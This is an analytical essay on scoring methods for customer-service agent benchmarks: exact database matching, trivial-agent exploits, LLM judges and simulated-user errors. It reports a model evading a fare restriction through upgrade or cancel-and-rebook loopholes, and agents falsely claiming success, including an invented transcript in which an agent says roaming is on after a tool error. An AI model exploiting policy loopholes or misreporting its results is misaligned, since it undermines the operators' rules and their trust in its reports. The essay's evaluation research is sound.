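Zhu and colleagues also considered an agent that outputs the entire database. It passes 40 percent of the airline tasks and 9.6 percent of the retail tasks. The silent agent also passes most of these tasks. The rest, about one airline task and four retail tasks, require text that appears word for word in the database, so the agent's output includes it. Some required text, such as the single character "4" in one of their examples, is so short that even a random reply might contain it.

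A real agent couldn't easily print the whole database, since its tools return one record at a time, but it could paste everything it finds about a customer into the chat. Task writers can easily make this copying useless by requiring a number the agent has to calculate, such as the $41.64 in Mei's task.

An agent that never answers is a harder problem, because a good agent has to refuse some customers. Deleting the tasks that test this would make the benchmark worse, since an agent that grants every request would then get full marks. The existing check catches agents that grant requests they should refuse, but it can't distinguish an agent that read the booking and explained the refusal from one that never answered.

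EvalScope's *tau2 bench* page shows the answer key for one of these tasks from τ²-bench, in which a customer asks about cancelling reservation Q69X3R. The key lists two look-ups, for the customer's profile and the reservation. It has no required text, and its only other condition is a plain-English sentence, "Agent should not approve the cancellation," which an agent that does nothing also satisfies.

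Whether the look-ups affect the score depends on the scoring implementation. *SENTINEL* (2026), a method for training customer-service agents, describes the airline and retail check as covering the final database and the information the agent must give the customer. Reading a record doesn't change the database, so the silent agent passes under that rule. Inspect Evals describes its airline scoring as also requiring the correct tool calls and using a language model to grade the plain-English conditions. If the look-ups count among those calls, the silent agent fails. GPT-5 scored 58.0 percent on the airline tasks under this version and 62.5 percent on the public leaderboard. The standard error is 7.1 points, so the gap is too small to show whether the stricter rule affects scores.

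Requiring look-ups can also produce false fails. The reservation record holds the booking time, cabin and insurance, which are most of what the agent needs to judge a cancellation. An agent that goes straight to that record and refuses has done nothing wrong, but it would fail if the answer key also required the profile look-up. The task writer should require a look-up only if no agent could know the answer without it.

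Requiring an explanation is better in principle, since the customer needs one, but substring matching is a poor way to check for it. An agent can say that a ticket is "non-refundable", that the fare "can't be refunded" or that the customer "won't get any money back". A list of accepted phrases will either miss some good refusals or be so loose that it also matches "this ticket is refundable".

*SENTINEL* avoids the problem in most refusal tasks by adding a request that the agent should fulfill. Of 932 banking tasks written to train agents, 580 involve a refusal. In 559 of these, the customer first asks for something the bank's rules forbid, pushes back once or twice, and then makes another request. Fulfilling that request must change the bank's records, so an agent that does nothing fails. The other 21 tasks contain only a refusal. The scoring still doesn't check the agent's stated reason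 for refusing, but the agent has to stay in the conversation and know which request to act on.

Liu's audit gives a rough idea of how much these passes can add to a score. The agent with the missing scores had passed 30 percent of its episodes on 41 of the airline tasks. When Liu applied the reward function to the episodes it had skipped, the pass rate rose to 43 percent. On the tasks that require a change to the database, the rate rose only from 28 to 33 percent. Most of the overall gain came from tasks where the annotated actions only read the database, so any agent that left the database unchanged passed. Some of those episodes may well have contained proper refusals, but the rule can't identify which.

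### Correct work that leaves different records

Comparing whole databases also fails good agents over details that don't matter. *SENTINEL* replayed 2,572 failed runs on Sierra's banking tasks and found several tasks that no correct agent could reliably pass.

The tool that closes a bank account, for example, has an optional field for a reason and saves whatever the agent types there. The answer key leaves the field blank, so an agent that enters any reason produces a database that doesn't match. This mismatch affected eight of the 97 banking tasks. In tasks with an identity check, the agent records the current time, and "2025-11-14T03:40:00" failed because the key had "2025-11-14 03:40:00 EST".

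The database also logged everything the simulated customers did with their own tools, including failed attempts. If a customer tried to deposit a cheque with the wrong account number and then corrected it, the logged mistake caused the agent to fail the task.

*SENTINEL* fixed these faults in the tools and kept the comparison exact. The account tool now saves a standard reason whatever the agent enters, equivalent ways of writing the current time become one form, and the log records only customer actions that change something. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, loosens the comparison instead. It accepts decimal numbers within a margin set for each column, compares dates by day, and normalises text before comparing it. An agent still gets 0 if one row of its table is wrong.

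For Mei's task, a margin of 50 cents would accept both $54 and $42, so transcript B would pass. But *Argo-Bench* compares tables, where each number already has a column. A reward function for conversations would first have to find the numbers in the agent's sentences and match each one to the option it describes.

### When the agent finds another way

A scorer that accepts varied formats will still fail an agent that reaches an outcome the policy allows but the answer key doesn't. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an example from the τ²-bench airline domain. A customer wanted to move a basic economy flight by two days, and the answer key expected the agent to refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights, which the policy's wording permits. The model reasoned that this would cost more but was "a legitimate path within the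 policy". The benchmark scored the episode as a failure.

Anthropic's announcement presents this as an insightful and legitimate solution. Anthropic is more guarded in the system card, a technical document about the same model, where it describes a gap between following the letter and the spirit of the rules. The card also reports that the model sometimes cancelled a basic economy booking and made a new one, on the grounds that this wasn't a modification.

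Whether the upgrade evades the policy depends on the policy's purpose. Real airlines put restrictions on cheap tickets so that customers who want flexibility pay more for it. If this policy has the same purpose, a customer who upgrades has paid for flexibility as the airline intended. But according to the system card, the agent could downgrade the ticket again after changing the flights. If the airline then refunded the fare difference, the customer would have had the flexible ticket for free, which looks much more like evasion.

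Cancelling and rebooking is easier to judge. If the booking meets one of the airline's four grounds for cancellation, the customer is using two services that the policy offers. If it doesn't, the agent has broken the cancellation rule, whether or not the new booking counts as a modification.

It isn't obvious that the rule's author meant basic economy passengers to keep their flights, because the same policy explicitly lets them change cabin. Anthropic also found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy stated that it aimed to prevent any path to a modification. The original score of 0 therefore mostly reflected a gap in the wording.

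The effect on comparisons between models can be large. Anthropic also ran its models on a version with its own fixes to the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 percent on the original version and 87.8 percent on the corrected one, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70 and 77.4 percent. (A footnote in the same document gives 67.9 percent for Opus on the original version.) The fixes also dealt with other faults in the tasks and the grading, so the loopholes explain only part of the rise. Anthropic's own model had been losing points on the original test, which is a reason to read the individual fixes before relying on the new scores.

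### Accepting more than one final state

The direct remedy is to let the answer key hold several sequences of actions. The reward function replays each on a fresh copy of the database, and r_action becomes

r_action = 1 if h(final) is one of h(key₁), h(key₂), …, h(keyₘ), and 0 otherwise

where h is the hash and m is the number of acceptable outcomes. Sophia's two certificates need m = 2. But independent choices multiply. If the customer with the basic economy ticket could take either of two higher cabins, any of four flights and any of three payment methods, the key would need 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 entries, and an annotator who missed one would create a false fail. In this case it is easier to rewrite the policy so that it clearly allows or forbids the upgrade.

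Another option is to divide the database in two. For the records the task is about, the function tests a condition, for example that the customer has a seat on some flight on the new date and has paid the right fare. For everything else, it requires an exact match with the starting database. This still catches unrequested changes of the kind shown in transcript D, without the need to list every combination. However, it takes more work for each task, and a condition that is too loose will accept bad outcomes.

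Zhu and colleagues recommend that an answer key include every state that a correct solution can produce, and that the check cover unrelated records as well as relevant ones. They credit τ-bench with doing both. That seems right for unrelated records, but τ-bench's answer keys don't include every correct state. The retail cancellations had two acceptable reasons, and two different pairs of flights could satisfy the airline request.

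### Why benchmarks keep these rules

Developers still use exact matching despite its many known faults, partly because it is repeatable. Liu re-ran the reward function on the 1,951 airline episodes that it had originally scored and got the same result every time, without calling a language model. Computing a hash also takes very little computation, which matters when developers use the score for training, since training needs far more episodes than testing. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026), for example, uses τ-bench for training.

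The rules also avoid some of the biases that a language model judge may have. A long, confident message scores no better than a short one that contains the same numbers, and an agent can't get a pass by arguing that it succeeded. When a rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way each time, so someone can find the cause, correct it and rescore the old episodes. This kind of replay revealed the faults that *SENTINEL* lists. But repeatable scores can still be inaccurate, and transcript B would get its undeserved 0 on every run.

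Comparing final database states takes only a few lines of code, but it requires a working simulation of a shop or airline, with tools that change the records correctly. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* that such fully deterministic back ends are expensive to build and revise.

### Trivial agents as baselines

Developers can find many false passes before release by running agents that should not pass. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, checks that an agent that does nothing scores 0.000 and that the reference solution scores 1.000. The second check is just as important because it finds tasks that reject their own reference solution. Such checks are still rare in published results. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks and credited only GAIA, a test of general assistants, with reporting results for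 a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

If a benchmark needs some refusals, a score of zero for the silent agent may be unrealistic. The benchmark's developers can then publish the silent agent's score and report results separately for the tasks it passes and the tasks it fails. On the airline set, the silent agent passes 19 of the 50 tasks. Suppose one agent passes all 19 of those and 11 of the other 31, while another passes 7 of the 19 and 23 of the 31. Both score 60 percent, but the first may be refusing nearly everything, while the second completes most of the other tasks but grants many requests it should refuse.

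The silent agent passes 19 tasks, or 38 percent, but an agent that acts can fail those tasks by making a forbidden change. So 38 percent isn't a minimum score, and the GPT-4o agent scored below it. Subtracting 38 percent from every agent's score would therefore be a mistake.

An agent that makes random but valid tool calls should almost never produce the right database. If it sometimes does, the required change is probably too simple. An agent that answers every request with "I'm sorry, our policy doesn't allow that" is also worth adding. It is as easy to run as the silent agent, and it would expose a benchmark whose developers had stopped silent agents from passing by requiring only the word "sorry".

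## Scoring by assertions, milestones and language-model judges

A telecom episode in τ²-bench passes if the assertions show that the customer's phone works at the end. The reward function doesn't check any other records, so differences in time formats and optional fields, which can cause false failures in an exact comparison, don't affect the score. Harmful changes to those records also go undetected. If an agent restores John Smith's signal but moves him to a more expensive plan without asking, his phone still connects and the episode scores 1, whereas a comparison of the whole database would give it 0.

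Barres and colleagues list five scoring criteria that a τ²-bench task can use. Two are the database comparison and text search from τ-bench. The others are state assertions, action matching, and plain-English assertions about the conversation, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". Action matching requires every action in the annotated solution to appear somewhere in the episode. The telecom tasks use only state assertions.

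### Turning on roaming for one customer

In this invented task, Ana is abroad and has no mobile data because roaming is off on her line. Under the policy, roaming costs $10, and the agent must state the price and get her agreement before turning it on. The annotated solution has three actions: find Ana by phone number, read her line's details, and enable roaming. The state assertion tests whether her phone has a working data connection.

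| What the agent does | Action matching | State assertion | Transcript judge | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. It takes all three actions, and Ana agrees to the $10 before it enables roaming. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B. Ana reads her customer and line numbers from a bill, so the agent skips both look-ups. She agrees to the $10 and it enables roaming. | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C. It takes all three actions but never mentions the price. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
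| D. As in A, but the roaming tool returns an error. The agent tells Ana that roaming is on. | 1 | 0 | 0 if the judge checks the tool's reply, 1 if it believes the agent | 0 |

In episode B, the agent takes a shortcut that saves Ana some time. Action matching marks the episode as a failure, but the state assertion passes it because her phone works. In episode C, the phone also works and the final records are the same as in episode A, so no check of the final state can distinguish the two. A language model that reads the transcript can look for the price and for Ana's agreement. The results in the judge column hold only if the model reads the transcript correctly, which it often doesn't.

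### Required changes, milestones and forbidden events

Action matching is more forgiving if it covers only actions that change something. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,120 phone-assistant scenarios from Meta, lets the agent read freely but compares every write with an annotated list. Episode B would pass under this rule. The agent must call the same write tools as in the list, the same number of times. The verifier compares identifiers exactly, uses a language model to grade free text such as the body of an email, and checks that actions which depend on each other happen in the right order.

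Checking the writes catches an agent that changes an address and then changes it back, which a comparison of final databases misses. But it fails any agent that reaches a good outcome through writes other than those the annotator specified. Claude Opus 4.5's upgrade of a basic economy ticket before changing the flights would still score 0 unless the annotator had thought of it.

*ToolSandbox* (2024), a test with 34 tools and 1,032 cases, specifies only the key events. It calls events that must happen milestones and events that must not happen minefields. A directed acyclic graph (a set of arrows that never loop back) records which milestones must come before others. In one task, the agent must search the contacts before it sends a message, but it can do the search before or after another preparatory step. The score measures how closely an episode matches the milestones, so it gives developers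 some idea of how far a failed agent got.

Minefields suit tasks in which the agent should refuse, since the designer can forbid the cancellation call. But an agent that never answers triggers no minefield, so these tasks also need a milestone. For Ana's task, a milestone could require "$10" in a message before the roaming call. That would catch episode C without a language model, but it would pass an agent that quoted the price and enabled roaming without waiting for Ana's reply. A milestone that names a particular look-up tool will fail the shortcut in episode B, as action matching does.

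### Rubrics graded by a language model

A rubric is a list of criteria that a language model, called the judge, applies to the transcript. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Apple's extension of ToolSandbox to tasks with images, uses five criteria. The agent must complete the task, follow the details of the request, use its tools validly, cause no side effects and give accurate information. An episode passes only if it meets all five. The judge may rely on tool results and database records but not on the agent's own claims, which should deal with episode D.

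The partial-credit score for the final state pairs each change the agent made with the closest expected change. Of the episodes that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, 52 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus still failed the rubric. Many of those episodes contained a wrong name or an extra record, which an exact comparison would also have rejected, so these figures don't show that a judge catches twice as many failures as a state check.

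Judges can also be too generous. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) had three psychologists score agents' transcripts without seeing the judge's scores. The judge matched them on 91.8 percent of 1,080 rubric items. When they disagreed, the judge most often gave full marks where the psychologists gave half. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors in web tasks. One agent failed to apply a search filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the cart, and the judge credited it with the purchase.

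### Inferring the final state without a database

AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps, took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months to build. To avoid that much engineering work, Chuang and colleagues at PayPal replaced the simulated business with language models. In their proxy state-based evaluation, one model generates the tools' replies, another infers from the transcript what the database would now contain, and a judge compares the inferred state with the expected one.

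They wrote 208 scenarios, of which they kept 51 for testing. Each has five parts:

| Part | Example | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| User goal | Sarah Cook wants white running shoes in size 10 that her balance can cover. If the balance is too low, the agent should load money. It should buy nothing yet. | Simulated user, judge |
| User facts | Her name, email and shoe preferences. She always adds $200 at a time. | Simulated user, judge |
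| System facts | Her balance is $100. The catalog has running shoes at $139, training shoes at $89 and hiking shoes at $279. | Simulated tools, state tracker, judge |
| Expected final state | A balance of $300 and no purchases. | Judge |
| Expected agent behavior | The agent shows no shoes, because all the running shoes cost more than her $100 balance. | Judge |

The agent sends its tool requests in plain English. After each reply, the state tracker rereads the whole history and writes out the current state, so an early mistake is less likely to carry forward. It records a change only if the tool reported success. At the end, the judge decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault. A separate judge found facts made up by the tools in 1.33 percent of episodes and by the simulated user in 0.67 percent.

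Sarah's scenario appears to have a wrong answer key. After the agent adds $200, she has $300, which is enough for the $139 running shoes, and they come in white and in size 10. An agent that loads the money and shows her those shoes has done what she asked, but the expected behavior rules it out. The writer may have meant that the agent should show nothing before loading the money, but the scenario doesn't include that condition. The judge treats the scenario as correct, so it can't catch this kind of mistake.

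The evidence for the judge is also weaker than the overall agreement rate suggests. Chuang and colleagues report that human and model judgments agree more than 90 percent of the time, based on 50 conversations that two experts labelled independently. The two experts and the judge all agreed on 94.7 percent of the labels for invented tool facts, 94.7 percent for invented user facts, and only 82.7 percent for whether the agent reached the goal. The reported figure may be the average of these three, which is 90.7 percent. But only goal completion determines the score, and agreement about invented facts is easy to reach when they are so rare.

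The 82.7 percent figure also doesn't fit a sample of 50 conversations, since 41 of 50 would be 82 percent and 42 would be 84. It would fit 62 of 75 conversations, or 124 of the 150 pairwise comparisons between three raters, so either the sample or the measure probably differs from the description. Three-way agreement is a demanding measure, though, because disagreement between the two experts also lowers it. The state tracker did better in its own test, where a majority of three annotators accepted 92 percent of 50 inferred states.

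The scores also depend on which models run the simulation. GPT-5 completed 85.8 percent of the goals in the default setup, 75.8 percent when GPT-5 ran the simulation and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged, and 86.6 percent when Gemini 2.5 Pro did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge for both the lowest and the highest score, so the simulated tools, user or state tracker must account for much of the difference. The five agents tested ranked in the same order in all three setups, so the method is more useful for comparing agents within one setup than for estimating how often an agent succeeds.

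### Validating a judge

In *Skill Coverage* (2026), two people first label a sample independently to test whether the rubric is clear enough for humans to agree. The judge then labels the same sample, and the researchers compare the results before freezing the judge's prompt and applying it to everything else. This order is sensible because a better judge won't help much if two people can't agree on whether an episode passed.

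Raw agreement is a poor summary when most episodes pass. Suppose a person and a judge each score the same 100 episodes:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Person fails | 5 | 10 | 15 |

They agree on 90 episodes. But two raters who each passed 85 percent of episodes at random would agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually fill:

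κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

A judge that passed every episode would agree with this person 85 percent of the time and have a kappa of 0. The judge in the table is better than that, but it still passes 5 of the 15 episodes that should fail.

Similar raw agreement can give a quite different kappa when passes and fails are more balanced. In *D3-Gym* (2026), which builds data-analysis tasks, a judge agreed with a human on 48 of 52 outputs, or 92.3 percent. Because the human rejected about 40 percent of the outputs, kappa was also high, at 0.85. Ma and colleagues report 77 percent agreement but a kappa of only 0.14 for the judge that grades their simulated users. The human had passed 90 of those 100 episodes, so a judge that passed every episode would have reached 90 percent agreement.

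Small samples also make these estimates imprecise. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports agreement on 87 of 100 episodes, with a 95 percent interval from 79.0 to 92.2 percent. The interval is much wider for error rates on the rarer outcome. With 5 wrong passes among 15 failed episodes, it runs from about 12 to 62 percent. Labeling extra failed episodes therefore makes sense, even if it makes the sample less representative.

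A benchmark that scores whole episodes should also report how often its judge agrees with humans on whole episodes. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7 percent agreement with humans on individual criteria. If an episode had to meet five criteria and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would agree with humans on all five only about 80 percent of the time. Errors may well cluster in the same episodes, though, which would raise that figure. Two judge models compared in *iPrefBench* agreed with each other on 95.9 percent of criteria and 96.4 percent of whole tasks.

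### Separate rates for false passes and false fails

Kappa doesn't show which way a judge errs. Ma and colleagues had three experts label 100 episodes without seeing the judges' verdicts, took the majority label, and compared four judges' verdicts with it. In this table, the false-pass rate is the share of failed episodes that the judge passed, and the false-fail rate is the share of successful episodes that it failed.

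| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | False-pass rate | False-fail rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86% | 0.71 | 3.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 0.74 | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 0.68 | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 0.58 | 3.6% | 40.9% |

The Claude and Qwen judges look almost equal on agreement and kappa, but they would give quite different scores. If an agent's true success rate is s, the judge will on average report

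s × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − s) × false-pass rate

If an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time, its measured success rate would be about 78 percent with the Qwen judge and about 59 percent with the Claude judge. If it succeeds 20 percent of the time, the measured rates would be 33 percent with Qwen and 17 percent with Claude. The Qwen judge mainly overestimates the weak agent, while the Claude judge mainly underestimates the strong one. Ma and colleagues chose the Claude judge because they preferred to underestimate agents. That is reasonable, but it means their best score of 48.8 percent is probably well below the true rate.

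### Rules and judges compared with human labels

Lù and colleagues tested both kinds of grader on 1,302 episodes, produced by four agents on five web benchmarks. Six experts labelled the episodes, and on a subset a second annotator agreed with the first 89.3 percent of the time. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine graduate students label 931 episodes from phone apps, with two to four labels for each. They compared judges with the built-in rules on the episodes from AndroidWorld, a benchmark that checks the phone's state. Froger and colleagues used 450 labelled episodes to compare their write-action verifier with a language model prompted with the same criteria.

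Precision is the share of passes that were deserved, and recall is the share of successful episodes that passed.

| Tasks | Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web (Lù and colleagues) | Benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| | GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Phone apps (Wang, Gu and colleagues) | AndroidWorld's rules | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| | GPT-5-mini judge | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone assistant (Froger and colleagues) | Write-action verifier | 99% | 95% |
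| | Language model only | 53% | 83% |

In the web and phone-app studies, the rules rejected more good work than the judges did but accepted less bad work. On one web task, the rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that gave it in a full sentence. The write-action verifier did better on both measures, probably because it uses a language model only where wording can vary. However, according to *ARE* (2025), which describes the platform behind Gaia2, the human labels recorded what the verifier should have decided. The 99 percent therefore shows that the verifier applies its answer keys as intended, but the keys could still be wrong.

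These errors can change which agent looks better. On WebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3 percent and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3 percent. Qwen2.5-VL nevertheless scored higher than GPT-4o under both the rules (29.5 to 25.6 percent) and the GPT-4o judge (52.6 to 50.0 percent). Agreement between two automatic graders is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The choice of model also affects whether a judge's errors are mostly false passes or false fails. Wang, Gu and colleagues tried six judging methods with five models, and accuracy ranged from 76.4 to 90.9 percent. Among episodes that at least four of five existing methods got wrong, 30 of 48 errors with GPT-5-mini were false fails, while 71 of 78 with Qwen2.5-VL were false passes. A plain prompt with a series of screenshots was never significantly less accurate than the more elaborate, purpose-built methods.

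None of these figures transfers directly to customer service. A judge of Ana's episode can read every tool result as text, which is probably easier than interpreting screenshots, but it also has to apply a long policy. The models have also improved since these tests, so a developer needs to measure their judge on their own tasks.

### Repeated judging and related models

Running a judge several times on the same episodes measures its randomness. When Ma and colleagues ran theirs three times, the agents' average scores had standard deviations of only 0.95 and 0.79 points. But averages can stay stable even when verdicts on individual episodes change, because the changes can cancel out. As with simulator errors, such random mistakes lower pass^k more than mistakes that always affect the same tasks, so the developer should also report how often the verdict on a single episode changes.

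Running a judge repeatedly can't correct a mistake that it makes every time. Combining different judging methods can help, and requiring more votes for a pass reduces false passes but increases false failures. With GPT-5-mini and six methods, Wang, Gu and colleagues got 90.0 percent precision and 93.3 percent recall when a pass required three votes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1 percent but cut recall to 67.4 percent.

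A judge might also favor agents built on the same family of models, but the evidence is mixed. Ma and colleagues found that their Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher. Their Claude judge showed almost no such preference. The comparison across all agents had no human labels, so it can't show whether the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents too high or the Gemini judge scored them too low. Wang, Gu and colleagues had human labels and found that an older Qwen judge was stricter with an agent from its own family. After adjusting for general differences between judges and agents, its false-pass rate was 8.8 points lower for that agent. Since the direction of the bias is hard to predict, it is safest to rescore the episodes with a judge from another family and check any disagreements by hand.

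### Choosing a rule for each task

*HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work alongside people, uses language-model judges only for questions that can't be answered from the environment's state. This is a good default because checks in code take little compute and are repeatable.

| Kind of task | Suitable rule |
|---|---|
| One correct outcome, fully visible in the records, such as returning a named item | Comparison of the whole database |
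| Many acceptable outcomes or repairs, such as restoring mobile data | State assertions, plus a check that unrelated records are unchanged |
| A required step that is a tool call, such as an identity check | State check plus a milestone |
| A required step in the conversation, such as consent to a price | State check plus one specific question to a judge |
| A request the agent must refuse | Forbidden calls, plus a judge's check that the customer received a correct explanation |
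| Advice or explanation with no effect on the records | Rubric judge with published error rates |
| A product whose tools don't exist yet | Proxy state, mainly for comparing agents |

Adding a judge to a state check can make the score less accurate. Suppose that in 100 episodes like Ana's, the agent acts correctly in 80, restores the user's data without consent in 10, and leaves it broken in 10. The state assertion alone gives a score of 90 percent, 10 points too high. If episodes also need approval from a judge with the Claude judge's error rates to pass, the score is about 59 percent, or 21 points too low. In this example, the judge makes the score more accurate only if it wrongly fails fewer than about one in eight correct episodes.

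A narrow question will probably get closer to that than a broad one. A person can check the answer to "Did Ana agree to the $10 before the agent enabled roaming?" in seconds, using two or three lines of the transcript. If the question is "Did the agent handle this well?", the judge may fail good episodes for reasons that aren't in the policy. Storing the state check and the judge's verdict separately also lets researchers rescore old episodes without rerunning the agents if they find a fault in the judge.

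## Making the simulated user follow its instructions

In one retail episode from τ²-bench, the agent asks the customer to confirm a change to order #W5061109. The simulated customer confirms, thanks the agent and sends the stop marker in the same message. The conversation ends before the agent can make the change, and the episode scores 0.

Barres and colleagues give this case as an example of a critical simulator error. Preventing such errors depends on instruction fidelity, or how closely a simulated user follows its instructions. A faithful simulator need not resemble a real customer, but if it departs from its instructions, the answer key may no longer fit the conversation.

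### The errors and their effects

| Error | Example | Usual effect on the agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers information early | A customer gives his name and phone number before the agent asks. | None, or a small help |
| Invents a fact | A customer who doesn't have her card details makes some up. | Hurts if the agent acts on the false detail, helps if it removes an obstacle |
| Claims an action it did not take | A customer reports switching off airplane mode, but the phone is still in it. | Hurts if the agent believes it and looks for another fault |
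| Accepts a forbidden outcome | A customer who should refuse store credit takes it. | Hurts, because the records no longer match the answer key |
| Forgets or confuses a request | A customer asks to return two items when one was for exchange. | Hurts |
| Stops too soon | A customer ends the conversation while confirming a change. | Hurts if a change was still due |
| Breaks a rule of the format | A customer sends a message and calls a tool in the same turn. | Usually none |

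The effect of a simulator error also depends on the task. If the agent should refuse a cancellation, a simulated customer who ends the conversation too soon leaves the database in the correct state, even if the agent was about to cancel. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, therefore tags simulator errors by whether they helped the agent, hindered it or made no difference.

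Estimates of how often each error occurs vary with the simulator. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50 conversations in which small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters played the customer. In 33 percent of the failures, the simulator confused or forgot part of its goal. In 23 percent it contradicted its instructions, and in 21 percent it stopped too early or never stopped. In the rest, it ran out of turns or got stuck on one request.

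Larger models make mistakes too. *AURA* (2025) reports a manual check of 50 airline conversations from the original τ-bench, in which GPT-4o played the customer. In 11 of them, the customer departed from its instructions, for example by volunteering information or leaving out details. Not all of these departures made the agent fail.

*EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, checks only for customer errors that could corrupt the result. Among 714 flagged calls, which could each have several errors, 63.9 percent ended too early, 52.9 percent broke the customer's decision rules and 28.6 percent lacked information the agent needed. Stopping too soon is a common error in most of these lists and one of the easiest to detect, since a program can check whether the customer's last message contains a confirmation or a new request.

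### The τ²-bench annotation study

Barres and colleagues measured errors in conversations where GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. Two annotators reviewed each conversation using the full transcript, the general guidelines for simulators, the instructions for that customer, and descriptions of any customer tools. They checked whether each customer turn followed the guidelines and instructions, used the tools correctly, and continued the conversation naturally. They classed an error as benign if the agent could still complete the task and critical otherwise.

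| Domain | Conversations | Critical errors | Benign errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) | 47 (47%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) | 20 (40%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) | 8 (16%) |

The table's caption in the first version of the paper reports no critical errors in telecom, but the table and the main text both give 6 percent.

The study gives good evidence that the simulated customer makes fewer mistakes in telecom than in retail. It made 8 errors in telecom and 20 in retail over the same number of conversations, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The evidence that it ruins fewer episodes in telecom is weak, because the gap in critical errors, 3 against 6, could easily be chance.

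The simulated user's most common error in retail and airline was breaking turn-taking rules (11 of the 20 retail errors and 19 of the 47 airline errors). Agents usually recover from these errors. Leaving out a required condition was rarer but did more damage. One simulated airline customer was supposed to ask for a human agent if his outbound flight was unavailable. When it was, he instead asked the agent to look for other flights and ended the conversation in the same message.

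In all eight telecom errors, the agent offered to transfer the customer to a human, and the customer agreed and sent the marker for a completed transfer, which ended the episode before the agent could call the transfer tool. Such an error is critical only if the answer key requires a transfer. A few lines of code that ignored the marker until the agent had called the tool would probably have prevented all eight.

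### Giving the customer a phone

Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom error rate to the customer's tools. The simulated phone has 15 tools that read its state and 15 that change it. The guidelines let the customer use a tool only when the agent asks, and take only one action at a time. The customer must report what the tool returns and never make up a result.

In the task where John Smith has no service, the agent asks whether airplane mode is on and whether he sees any signal bars. The simulator calls a status tool, then replies that airplane mode is on and there are no bars. The tool's output also shows that the SIM card is invalid, but the simulator doesn't mention this because the agent hasn't asked about it. When the simulator turns airplane mode off and the signal doesn't return, it reports that too.

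With the phone, ordinary code determines what John sees, so his script only needs to give his name, his number, his complaint, the mild frustration he shows if a repair fails, and the point at which he is satisfied. Without the phone, the script would have to describe what he sees after every possible sequence of repairs. A language model left to guess might well say that the first repair had worked, since that is how many support conversations go.

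Tools can determine only the facts stored on the simulated device, not whether a customer would accept store credit. The model playing the customer can also fail to call its tools. In a later test, a customer played by Gemma 26B, a small open model from Google, said it was turning off airplane mode but never called the tool, so the phone stayed in airplane mode. The agent still solved that task. A program can catch this error by comparing the customer's claims with the log of tool calls.

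### UserProxyBench

That example comes from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), which measured how much the choice of simulator matters when everything else stays the same. The agent was always GPT-5.5, and seven models each played the customer once in each of 375 tasks from Sierra's telecom, retail, banking and airline domains.

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria for each task. Each criterion had to quote the passage in the customer's instructions or the general guidelines that it was based on, and could concern only the customer's behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the criteria. Claude Opus 4.8 then graded the episodes without knowing which model had played the customer. The fidelity score is

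fᵢ = cᵢ₁ × cᵢ₂ × … × cᵢₘ

fidelity = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

where cᵢⱼ is 1 if the customer met criterion j in episode i and 0 if not, m is the number of criteria that apply, and N is the number of episodes. One broken rule makes the whole episode count as unfaithful. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulator that met each one 97 percent of the time, independently, would have a fidelity of only about 0.84.

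| Simulator | Cost per episode | Agent's mean reward | Fidelity | Fidelity in telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $0.056 | 0.796 | 0.864 | 0.711 |
| Gemma 31B | $0.018 | 0.737 | 0.845 | 0.781 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.184 | 0.784 | 0.778 | 0.474 |
| Gemma 26B | $0.015 | 0.720 | 0.759 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.006 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | $0.025 | 0.779 | 0.612 | 0.254 |
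| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.014 | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.325 |

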